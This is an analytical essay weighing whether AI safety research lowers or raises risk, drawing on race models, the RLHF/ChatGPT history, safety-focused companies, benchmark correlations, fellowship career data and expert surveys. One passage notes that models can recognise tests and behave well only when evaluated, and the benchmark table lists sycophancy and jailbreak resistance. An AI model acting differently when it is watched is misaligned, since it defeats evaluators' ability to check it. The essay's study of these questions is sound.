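*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows how a safety improvement can backfire. In its model, two states compete for a military or political advantage from a new technology, such as AI weapons. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states. States learn over time, and one that has fully mastered the technology can use it without danger. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a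 disaster, −e if it loses, and 0 if it wins, where e is again the enmity, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the two states are level and one step short of mastery, with an enmity of 0.3. An attempt with the weaker version wins 45 per cent of the time, causes a disaster 5 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. An attempt with the powerful version wins 73 per cent of the time, causes a disaster 22 per cent of the time and does nothing the other 5 per cent. In each period, each state has a one in four chance of reaching mastery.

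If both states use the weaker version, the race has an 8.7 per cent chance of ending in disaster and each state's expected loss is 0.224. A state that switched to the powerful version for one period would act before its rival and almost never be beaten, but the added danger would raise its expected loss to 0.234, so neither state switches.

Now suppose researchers cut the powerful version's risk from 22 to 20 per cent. A state that switches to it expects to lose 0.214, less than the 0.224 it expects to lose by staying with the weaker version, so caution is no longer an equilibrium. Once both states use the powerful version, the chance of disaster is 21 per cent and each expects to lose 0.33. Both are worse off than before the research, but neither would gain by being the only one to go back to the weaker version.

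The tipping point in this case is a risk of 21 per cent per attempt. While the risk is higher than that and both states are cautious, making the powerful version safer has no effect because neither state uses it. Once the risk per attempt falls below 21 per cent, the total risk jumps. It then falls as the technology gets safer, but returns to its original level only when the risk per attempt drops to 8.3 per cent. Stafford and colleagues prove that such a tipping point exists for evenly matched competitors if the weaker version's performance is in an intermediate range and its risk is low enough.

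The same improvement can also lower risk, depending on what the states were doing beforehand:

| Enmity | What both states did before | Total risk with the powerful version at 22% | Total risk with the powerful version at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Used the weaker version | 8.7% | 21.0% |
| 0.3 | Used the powerful version | 23.1% | 21.0% |
| 0.6 | Used the powerful version | 23.1% | 21.0% |

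The outcome in the second row is possible because, even at 22 per cent, neither state gains by being cautious alone. Stafford and colleagues concentrate on the equilibrium with the least risk, which makes harm from safety research easier to find, because states must be holding back before research can lead them to stop. In the third row, the states hate losing so much that the tipping point is about 34 per cent, and they were already past it before the research began. Oddly, safety research is therefore more likely to help when rivals are more hostile, though hostility itself never makes the race safer.

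The effect on risk also depends on which version the researchers make safer. If they had cut the weaker version's risk from 5 to 3 per cent and left the powerful one unchanged, the total risk would have fallen from 8.7 to 5.2 per cent. The tipping point would also have fallen to about 18 per cent, making the states less inclined to choose the powerful version. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes do more good by working on a less powerful version, or by waiting to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially.

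### Models from 2026

In the example with the two states, a safety gain does harm by making them switch from one kind of behaviour to another. More recently, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) showed in *Racing to Ruin* that a safety gain can also do harm gradually. They study two firms that develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Developing gets more dangerous as the technology advances, and stopping ends the danger. Roughly, the firms stop when the risk of going a little further outweighs the extra profit.

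In one of their examples, when the firms are level, going further raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 per period. The hazard, or rate of disaster, starts at 0.4 and grows by a factor of about 1.5 each period. If the firms go as far as the model allows, they stop after 1.7 periods, when the hazard reaches the same 0.8, and the total probability of disaster is 63 per cent. If safety research halves the hazard at every stage of development, the total risk after 1.7 periods is only 39 per cent. But the hazard is then still well below 0.8, so the firms continue for 3.5 periods, and the total risk reaches 78 per cent.

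Safety work can raise total risk even when the firms aren't rivals. In one case, the two firms always split the market evenly, so neither gains by pulling ahead, and further development raises profit at a rate of 0.3. Halving the starting hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 then raises the total risk from 22 to 39 per cent. The firms accept the extra risk because they earn more profit, but people who share the risk without sharing the profit are worse off.

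Firms in the second model can slow down and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let safety research push forward a threshold of capability below which there is no danger. The threshold advances at speed g, while firms can develop at any speed up to 1. They can pace themselves by staying level with the threshold, or race ahead of it and risk a disaster. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, two level firms can keep pacing for good only if

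λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β),

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, permanent pacing is an equilibrium only if the hazard is at least 0.5. If the firms are pacing at a hazard of 0.6 and researchers reduce it to 0.4, permanent pacing is no longer an equilibrium. If the firms then race permanently, disaster is eventually certain. But if researchers also speed up the threshold to g = 0.7, the minimum hazard falls to 0.3 and the firms can pace again. In this model, safety work can therefore do harm by making it less deadly to run ahead of what is known to be safe, while work that extends what is known to be safe helps to sustain restraint. Neither kind of work guarantees racing or pacing, since both are possible over a wide range of hazards.

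Compensation can also be too weak to cancel a safety gain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to devote to capability research. At first they devote 5 per cent of it to safety, and their race carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Requiring all three to devote 25 per cent to safety lowers the chance to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on capability research, chosen to suit the companies as a group, lowers it to 4.1 per cent. Gan describes the figures as a scenario, not an estimate, and takes the 75 per cent from someone else's worked example, so the ranking of the two policies is more informative than the percentages.

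Gan also finds that the race slows to the coordinated pace if every company immediately publishes its capability findings, because no company can then get ahead. In practice, companies publish more slowly and less completely, and their findings also reach foreign rivals. But the result still complicates the break-even formula, which counts any capabilities progress as harm regardless of who has access to it.

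### What the harmful results depend on

The models differ on how the closeness of a race affects safety. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a narrow lead takes fewer precautions. Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than one in which a competitor has fallen behind, if enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a chance. Such a laggard takes more risks, and may become more careful once it catches up. A laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives this some support, since players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players risk much less than a company or a state does, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

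In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a method that makes precautions less burdensome helps because it encourages teams to take more of them. States in Stafford's model face a different choice, because the improvement makes their most dangerous option safer without making it weaker. An alignment method could have either effect, depending on whether companies use it to make the systems they already sell more reliable or to release a system they would otherwise have kept back.

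Most of these models assume that every competitor benefits from a safety gain. The *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, an interactive tool from the AI governance research centre GovAI, starts from a breakthrough that can align many AI systems, though not all, with little loss of performance, and that researchers share with every relevant company and government. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that even then technical safety research may not be enough alone, and that people also need to consider how to deploy it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. It finds that subsidising only the more safety-conscious developers doesn't reliably make the race safer unless they care about safety much more than their competitors do.

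The models also seem to differ on whether information about rivals raises risk. In Armstrong's model, teams choose only once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to judge how much safety they can keep and still win. In both models by Fudenberg and Koh, firms watch each other over time, and a firm has more reason to slow down if its rival will notice and do the same. Researchers might therefore do harm by ranking companies by capability and do good by helping them verify each other's restraint.

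### From the models to a real entrant

These models represent a safety gain as a change in one parameter, and none of them represents individual researchers. To apply a model to a real person, one has to decide which parameter her work changes. A single engineer might make the current product safer, make it more profitable, and make its successor look safe enough to release. Some of these changes raise risk and others lower it, and no model includes all three.

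One researcher's contribution is also tiny compared with the changes in these examples. Suppose the two states are using the weaker version, and nobody knows exactly where the tipping point is, but it lies somewhere in the ten percentage points below the powerful version's current risk of 22 per cent. A researcher who lowers that risk by 10 microdooms has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the states to switch to the powerful version. If they switch, the total risk rises by about 14 percentage points, so on average she adds about 14 microdooms. If the states were already using the powerful version, she would lower the total risk by about 10 microdooms. Almost everyone who did such work while the states were using the weaker version would see no effect, so people looking at the record would have little warning of the harm.

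The developers in these models also know how dangerous their technology is. Real developers may underestimate the danger and already use the powerful version, in which case making it safer is more likely to help. Or they may overestimate what a new safety method achieves and take more risk than the models predict. Whether safety work helps depends too on how much companies mind losing to one another, which nobody has measured on the models' scale. In the example with the two states, raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.6 was enough to turn a harmful improvement into a useful one.

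## What past cases and measurements show

The numbers in these models are mostly invented, and past cases are the obvious place to look for real ones. People who wanted to make AI safe have clearly changed the course of AI at least twice, by developing RLHF and by founding and staffing companies that now lead the industry. Their work is fairly well documented, but any account of what would have happened without them is a matter of judgment.

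### How an alignment method ended up in ChatGPT

RLHF is the best-documented case because one of the people responsible has explained what he did and his critics have publicly replied. Christiano (2023) defends his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

Christiano says that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI systems on human judgments because the judgments were too expensive to collect. They therefore had little interest in his worry that people would one day have to judge actions whose consequences they couldn't evaluate. He hoped that getting the basic method to work would interest researchers in its flaws. He first considered testing it with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.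 The project succeeded, and the team published the results in 2017.

Getting to a product took several more years. A first attempt with language models, in mid-2017, didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team and finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. He saw the method as a step towards having AI systems debate each other. Christiano took over when Irving left, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some members then started putting it into OpenAI's products and became a separate team. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months later, which analysts at the bank UBS called the fastest growth of any consumer application in history.

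Christiano still thinks the early work had significant value. In a footnote he added long after the post, he "wildly" guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not one of the top ten. He estimates that it sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

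Christiano's critics think the harm was much greater. One, in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, said that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that other differences mattered more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users, made it easy for anyone to try, and released it when few people realised how good language models had become. He expected that training on good example dialogues instead of using RLHF would have produced much the same excitement.

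Two earlier OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and text-davinci-002 by having it imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the gain from RLHF was real but modest. However, OpenAI may also have changed other things, such as the underlying training data. And since text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, some people would say it used RLHF too. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft built it without RLHF, and the critic thought the result was not commercially viable. If the guess was right, RLHF mattered a great deal, but this is only one product.

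The two sides came closer to agreeing on the effect of ChatGPT itself. The critic thought its success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. A defender of RLHF found this implausible until the critic explained that, by the same broad definition, total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. The defender then estimated that an increase of 2 to 5 per cent could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that cancelling the release of ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic thought this extra investment would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar as average AI spending, which would turn one or two weeks into three to ten.

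These estimates cover the whole product, but alignment researchers are responsible only for the part that would not have happened without them. Christiano doubted that this part was large. He replied to the critic that John Schulman's team at OpenAI built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it removed an obstacle to commercial AI. In the critic's view, the most likely replacement was therefore someone else the safety community could have talked out of the work.

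Their disagreement about replacement matters more than their disagreement about ChatGPT. If ChatGPT brought powerful AI forward by four weeks, RLHF accounted for half of this, and there was a 75% chance that someone else would have supplied an equally good method in time, then alignment researchers brought powerful AI forward by an expected half a week. If ChatGPT brought it forward by ten weeks, all because of RLHF, and the chance of a substitute was only 25%, the expected effect was seven and a half weeks.

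Another commenter tried to avoid such calculations by arguing that the work on RLHF was neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they would not have. The reply was that doing something sooner is the main effect anyone has in science, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefits before calling the work harmful overall. This is correct, though the chance that others would have developed RLHF reduces alignment researchers' credit as well as their blame.

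Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the training programme MATS, was still "50-50" on whether RLHF had advanced capabilities unnecessarily when The Cognitive Revolution interviewed him in January 2026 for *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He thought that someone else would soon have developed it, and that a delay of a year or two would have gained little because the safety field was then too small to use the time well. Much of the field's later growth came from the attention that ChatGPT brought to AI, and some kinds of safety research, such as experiments in which models debate each other, were not possible until models became more capable. Kidd's organisation grew in those years, so he may be inclined to see the growth as valuable, but his point about the size of the field seems right.

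The RLHF case shows that alignment research can produce a commercially important method whatever the researchers intended, but it doesn't show that RLHF raised risk. Estimates of the time lost run from days to weeks, and Christiano lists the benefits without quantifying them. The case is also a poor basis for predicting the effect of adding another researcher. People discuss it because it was so unusual, and if Christiano is right that he was among the hundred people who did most to speed up AI, most of the 1,100 people in the field in 2025 cannot have had a comparable effect.

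### Companies founded out of concern for safety

DeepMind and OpenAI both started with the stated mission of building safe AI for everyone's benefit, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company more focused on safety. The claim that concern about safety sped up AI is strongest for OpenAI. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but Google at first chose not to scale up its language models aggressively. OpenAI did, and the success of ChatGPT then led Google to move faster. Without OpenAI, which was founded partly because of worries about AI, these developments might have come years later.

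It might also have happened at about the same time. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the transformer came from ordinary researchers working on language, and that training it to predict large amounts of text was a natural next step. Alec Radford took that step at OpenAI, with no connection to alignment. An ambitious researcher like Radford would presumably have found another employer, but it is less clear that one would have spent as much on his idea.

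Anthropic's founding rationale was that useful safety research requires access to the most advanced models. Kidd agreed only in part when his interviewer raised this argument. In his view, researchers who study the inside of models can do excellent work on models somewhat behind the frontier, as they do at MATS. Researchers who study how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one have a better case for needing the most advanced models, because some of the failures they look for appear only as models improve.

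Kidd found another defence more convincing. If a company's models are safer and almost as good as the best, customers have an alternative, and regulators can point to it when they tell other companies to do the same. The company must stay close to the frontier for this to work, since few people will buy a much weaker product. But Kidd also said new companies now catch up with the frontier much faster than the frontier moves, so a careful company that advances the frontier may soon have careless ones close behind. He called the current race reckless, thought only governments could solve the problem, and believed the companies were mainly trying to make money.

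Two events in 2026 bear on this defence. In February, Anthropic rewrote the policy that governs how it develops more powerful models. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Ellen's argument that competitive pressure changes companies. Defenders can reply that a company that pauses alone lets its rivals overtake it. That may be true, but it means the company founded for safety will carry on like the others in a close race, when a pause would matter most.

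In September, Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match the commitment. He probably would not have done so for the head of a small research institute, which supports the defenders' argument that a place at the frontier brings influence. However, evaluators do not slow a company down by themselves, and the other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

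Critics can add that a company deserves less credit for calling to slow the race if it helped speed it up. How much it sped up the race depends on what its founders would have done otherwise. If they had stayed at OpenAI, the industry would have had one fewer strong competitor, but OpenAI would have kept some of its best researchers. If they had left the field, progress might have been slower and the remaining companies less careful. Nobody knows which of these was likely, so although the events of 2026 show something about how a safety-minded company behaves under pressure, they are very little evidence of whether the world is safer because the company exists.

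The case is also better evidence about founders than about researchers. The thousandth person to take up alignment research is unlikely to start a leading AI company. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that about 10 per cent of the programme's alumni have co-founded a start-up in AI safety, but most of its examples are research groups or small companies that build safety tools, so the pattern of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic may not repeat. Still, if one of several dozen start-ups did become a leading AI company, it could raise or lower risk by more than all the others combined.

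### Interpretability and the design of models

Critics also say that interpretability findings have helped engineers design better models. Supporting this in a particular case would require evidence that a designer knew of the finding, changed the model because of it, and got a better model as a result. It would also help to know whether trial and error would have led to the same change.

Published accounts of interpretability research usually cover only the finding. Anthropic, for instance, describes a fellowship project in which newcomers developed a way to trace some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. They released the tools, which other researchers can now use to alter a feature inside a model and observe how its output changes. Anthropic says the aim is to make targeted interventions and safety measures possible, and it doesn't mention any change to a model's design.

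A company's engineers could use such findings without telling anyone, so a lack of published examples would be only weak evidence that spillover is rare. There is better evidence that capabilities have helped interpretability than the reverse. Kidd said that interpretability became more fruitful as models grew large enough to contain coherent concepts that a researcher can find. So far, this case gives little reason to change anyone's estimate.

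### Safety tests that mostly measure capabilities

These three cases depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Measurement avoids such guesses but answers a narrower question. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of its kind. It examines whether benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, measure anything about safety that isn't simply a result of the models being more capable.

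They began by giving each model a capabilities score. They collected the results of 26 chatbot models on 12 benchmarks that test such things as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark so that its average was zero and its variance one. They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sum of the results in which the models differ most. The capabilities score of a model is

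score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where z₁ to z₁₂ are its rescaled results and w₁ to w₁₂ the weights, which are the same for every model. This one number captures about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results. It ranges from −7.56 for a very small model in the Qwen family to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large one.

Next, they ran the same models on safety benchmarks, rescaled so that a higher result always means a safer model, and correlated the results with the capabilities score. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on safety as on capabilities, and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. They also correlated the safety results with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train each model, for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

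| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people like | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 0.62 | 0.62 |
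| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

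For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average, and the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, used in American college admissions, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.4 as low. By these comparisons, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench measure general capability about as well as tests designed to do so. Ren and colleagues also find this problem in roughly half of the safety benchmarks they examined.

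Whether a safety measure also tracks a model's accuracy sometimes depends on the formula. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it says it is 70 per cent sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, for which lower is better, but this score also rewards accuracy. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent sure and right 60 per cent of the time, and its successor is always 90 per cent sure and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.09. A company that had only trained a more accurate model could present this as progress on honesty about uncertainty. Among language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone.

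A warning from a benchmark's designers may not prevent such misuse. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose answers are plain from the text, to check whether the model can read. Scores on these questions correlate with capabilities at 0.77. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported improvement on them as a safety result.

### What the correlations mean for risk

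The study compares finished models of different sizes from different developers. The simplest explanation for a high correlation between a safety benchmark and capabilities is that models trained with more compute got better at nearly everything, including the questions on safety tests. Spillover would mean that safety researchers had made the models safer and that this work had also made them more capable. The correlations aren't evidence of that, because they would look the same even if safety researchers had contributed nothing.

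Measuring spillover would require applying a safety method to one copy of a model, spending the same effort on ordinary improvements to another copy, and comparing their capabilities. Ren and colleagues come closest to this by comparing chat models with base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. Some of the best base models did better on MT-Bench than many chat models, so even on a test of what people like, general capability could outweigh the extra training. Calibration error was 11.5 per cent higher on average in the chat models, so the extra training came with a loss on one measure of safety. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the part of that training that alignment researchers developed.

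High correlations don't show that safety work raises risk, either. If models become more truthful just by getting bigger, a researcher who spends a year raising TruthfulQA scores may achieve only what the next model would have achieved anyway. Her work then makes almost no difference, and she could have done more good by working on sycophancy, which gets worse with scale. Her work does harm only if the higher scores falsely reassure people. Ren and colleagues explain why companies and researchers might present capability gains as safety progress, for example to impress the public or win grants, but they don't measure how often people believe these claims or what they do as a result.

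Conversely, a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark valuable, since a test that gave random results would have a correlation of about zero with everything. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't guarantee quality, and they left out several areas, such as transparency and hidden "trojan" behaviour, because no established benchmarks existed. Their conclusion that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to research goes further than their data. The correlations show that people who reason from intuition often misjudge what a present-day benchmark measures. But theorists mostly make claims about systems more capable than any of the 26, and the correlations have little bearing on those claims.

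The figures also describe models from 2024 and earlier, several of which belong to the same families and so are not fully independent. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers recheck the correlations as training methods change. Another reason to recheck them is that current systems, as Kidd noted, can often tell when they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test would improve on a safety benchmark as it became more capable, without becoming any safer in use. A high correlation, which in 2024 mostly suggested that a benchmark was redundant, might therefore hide a real danger in a model that can recognise tests.

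### Where people trained in safety programmes end up

Career data are more directly relevant to the effect of adding a researcher, because they show where people who join the field end up working. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS and the governance programme at GovAI. About 80 per cent were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. Clay estimated that another 4.5 per cent, or about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

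Critics worry most about those 30 people, but the estimate doesn't show how many of them build more capable models. A company also employs lawyers, security specialists and policy staff. One commenter asked Clay for a breakdown by company and role, which would be more useful than the total.

MATS gives similar figures for its alumni. *Apply to MATS 9.0* says that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the charity Redwood Research. That total doesn't separate companies from charities, which is the distinction that matters here. The best figure for a single company comes from Anthropic, which says that over 35 per cent of past fellows in its own programme went on to work there full-time on AI safety. More than 200 people have taken part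 since early 2025. If all of them had finished, at least 70 would have joined Anthropic's safety staff, compared with the 85 technical safety researchers whom the 2025 headcount listed at the three leading companies together. Anthropic's mentors choose these fellows and work with them for four months, so other programmes will surely send a smaller share to any one company.

These sources count different people in different ways:

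| Source | People covered | Working on AI safety | At leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay | 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships | About 80% | 4.5% outside safety teams; no figure for safety teams |
| *Apply to MATS 9.0* | MATS alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% | No separate figure |
| Anthropic | Past cohorts of its own fellowship | No overall figure | Over 35% at Anthropic, in safety |

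The 80 per cent figure is less reliable than the agreement between Clay and MATS suggests. Clay used LinkedIn profiles, so the data leave out anyone who didn't list the fellowship, and people who have left the field may have less reason to list it. The data also include people who were still in a fellowship. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety, judged who counted quickly and partly with AI tools, and describes the results as a rough indication. Several readers who know the field were surprised by how high the share was.

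Work on AI safety can also be temporary. About 11 per cent of the people in Clay's data went on to another fellowship. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* followed up the 36 people who stayed on after the main programme, about five months later. By then 61 per cent worked full-time on AI safety and another 22 per cent did some work related to it. A third were doing independent research, which usually lasts only as long as the grant that pays for it. It is not known where these people will be in five years.

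Taken at face value, the figures suggest that participants who take non-safety jobs at leading companies are unlikely to cancel the programmes' benefit. Of every 100 participants, about 80 work on safety and four or five hold such jobs. If each of the 80 lowers risk by one microdoom and the other participants have no effect, the four or five would each have to raise risk by about 18 microdooms to cancel the benefit. An exceptional engineer might do that, but the average is unlikely to be that high because the group includes lawyers and policy staff.

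This calculation has two weaknesses, and either could reverse its result. The first is that it assumes work on a safety team lowers risk, whereas many of the arguments about spillover and safety-washing concern those very teams. Our engineer with the chatbot would count among the 80. The mix of research topics gives the assumption slight support. Kidd said that about 27 per cent of the work in the MATS programme then under way was on testing models, 26 per cent on interpretability, and 18 per cent on supervising and restraining AI systems. The rest was on how AI agents behave, governance and security. None of these categories is simply about making products more useful, though people in several of them could end up doing that.

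The calculation also assumes that alumni would have had no effect without the fellowship, but some would have worked in AI anyway. A programme does extra good if it draws an engineer away from a capabilities team. If it introduces a mathematician to AI and he is building more powerful models two years later, it has done harm, even if most of his cohort stayed in safety. Clay has no data on what fellows would otherwise have done, and says that several people who run fellowships would very much like to know.

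## What surveys and interviews of experts have asked and found

Career data show where safety researchers go to work, but not whether those choices make the world safer. Since 2020, several surveys and interview projects have collected the views of people who know the field on AI risk and what to do about it. Most of the questions gave respondents no direct way to say that safety research does harm, so the lack of such answers is weaker evidence than it seems that experts think it does none.

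### Questions that rule out harm

In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) asked roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical AI safety research. The survey ran for 23 days in May 2021, and 44 people replied. Their median answer was 20 per cent and their mean about 30 per cent.

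This result is weaker support for adding researchers than it looks, because Bensinger's notes to respondents exclude any harm the researchers might do. He defined the research as good-quality work on getting highly capable AI systems to produce reliably beneficial outcomes, which leaves out work that backfires. He also asked respondents to compare our world with one that puts a huge effort into technical safety but is "otherwise maximally similar". In his example, ten thousand top researchers are copied into computers and work on the problem for what they experience as 200 years before anyone builds AGI. If nothing else differs between the two worlds, the extra research cannot have sped up AI, reassured policymakers or made companies race. These exclusions suited Bensinger's purpose, which was to find out how much risk comes from neglecting the technical problem. However, someone who thinks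 the next researcher will do harm could still have answered 20 per cent.

Some respondents found it hard to hold everything else fixed. One said that a civilisation willing to stop for such a project must be willing to give up some competitiveness, and that this alone would remove most of the risk. Another expected a world with so much technical research to do far more work on governance and ethics too. A third wondered whether the people building AGI would follow the researchers' blueprint.

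The answers are also little help in estimating one person's effect. Bensinger's example amounts to two million years of research. If that much work would cut risk by 20 percentage points, each year of it would cut risk by a tenth of a microdoom on average. A respondent could believe this and still think the next researcher will do a hundred times as much good, or none.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closer to asking about added researchers. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide the time of 100 new researchers among several risks to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that both groups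 gave AI the largest share in both surveys.

Participants could not assign a risk fewer than zero researchers, so those who thought AI safety research was useless and those who thought it was dangerous would both have given it none. The organisers also told participants to assume that the researchers could be effective in a wide range of fields. Still, the result is some evidence against widespread fear of harm, because anyone who expected AI safety research to backfire would presumably have sent the researchers elsewhere. The superforecasters' answers are especially interesting because their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was only 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the experts.

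The tournament also recorded the arguments participants made in their teams. One reason Hadshar lists for expecting less risk is that AI safety is a growing field and will keep growing. None of the main arguments listed is that safety work could increase risk. Participants may have considered that possibility and dismissed it, or it may never have come up.

### Whether safety should get more or less

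Some surveys let respondents say that a field should get less priority. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked published AI researchers whether society should prioritize AI safety research less or more than it does now. Most of the 2,778 respondents to its autumn 2023 survey said more.

A researcher might answer "less" because she thinks safety work is harmful or ineffective, or because she would rather fund something else, such as cancer research. "More" is also ambiguous, because many of these respondents build AI systems for a living, and some may want more safety research partly because it makes those systems more useful. Critics who worry about spillover would consider that effect harmful.

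In February, the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people due to attend its 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an event for those who lead work on existential risk. It published the answers of the 59 who consented. Respondents rated whether their community should, on the current margin, direct more or fewer resources towards each of several risks, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The mean was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI, the danger that motivates much alignment research, and +0.78 for takeover by people using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state. A critic could easily quote the negative score as evidence of harm, but the question was about how to allocate resources.

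The mean is only slightly negative, and would have been the same if eight people had answered "less" and the other 51 had chosen the midpoint. One commenter also objected that respondents could read the question in two ways. Some may have voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another.

On the fixed-budget reading, answering "less" means that resources should move elsewhere, which does not imply that the work does harm. Suppose a respondent thinks that one more researcher on misaligned AI would lower risk by 5 microdooms, and one more on human takeover would lower it by 8. If the number of salaries is fixed, moving one from misaligned AI to human takeover lowers risk by a further 3 microdooms, so she answers "less" for misaligned AI. A colleague who thinks that another researcher on misaligned AI would raise risk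 by 5 microdooms also answers "less". An interviewer could tell them apart by offering each an extra salary that can only fund research on misaligned AI, which she would accept and he would refuse.

The other answers suggest that most of these people would take the salary. One respondent considered every risk on the list extremely important and underfunded, and answered mainly according to which ones seemed most neglected. The negative mean came almost entirely from people who expect AGI after 2032, while those who expect it sooner leaned towards spending more on misaligned AI. People who expect more time may want to spread money over more problems, which seems a more likely explanation than a belief that the same research is harmful only if AGI is far away. In essays written for the event, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety lacks talent more than money, which they would be unlikely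 to say if they thought new researchers did harm.

Attendees could also choose up to three sub-fields that should get significantly more resources. Only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. Because each person could choose at most three, this shows only that most preferred other sub-fields.

Experts can agree on where new researchers go and still disagree about whether that is good. One respondent wanted the field to recruit more experienced people who could found and lead organisations, and said that most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs, which is fine". Ellen, who thinks safety researchers do harm by joining the leading companies, could accept that description of the fellowships but would not call it fine.

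### Risk with and without the field's work

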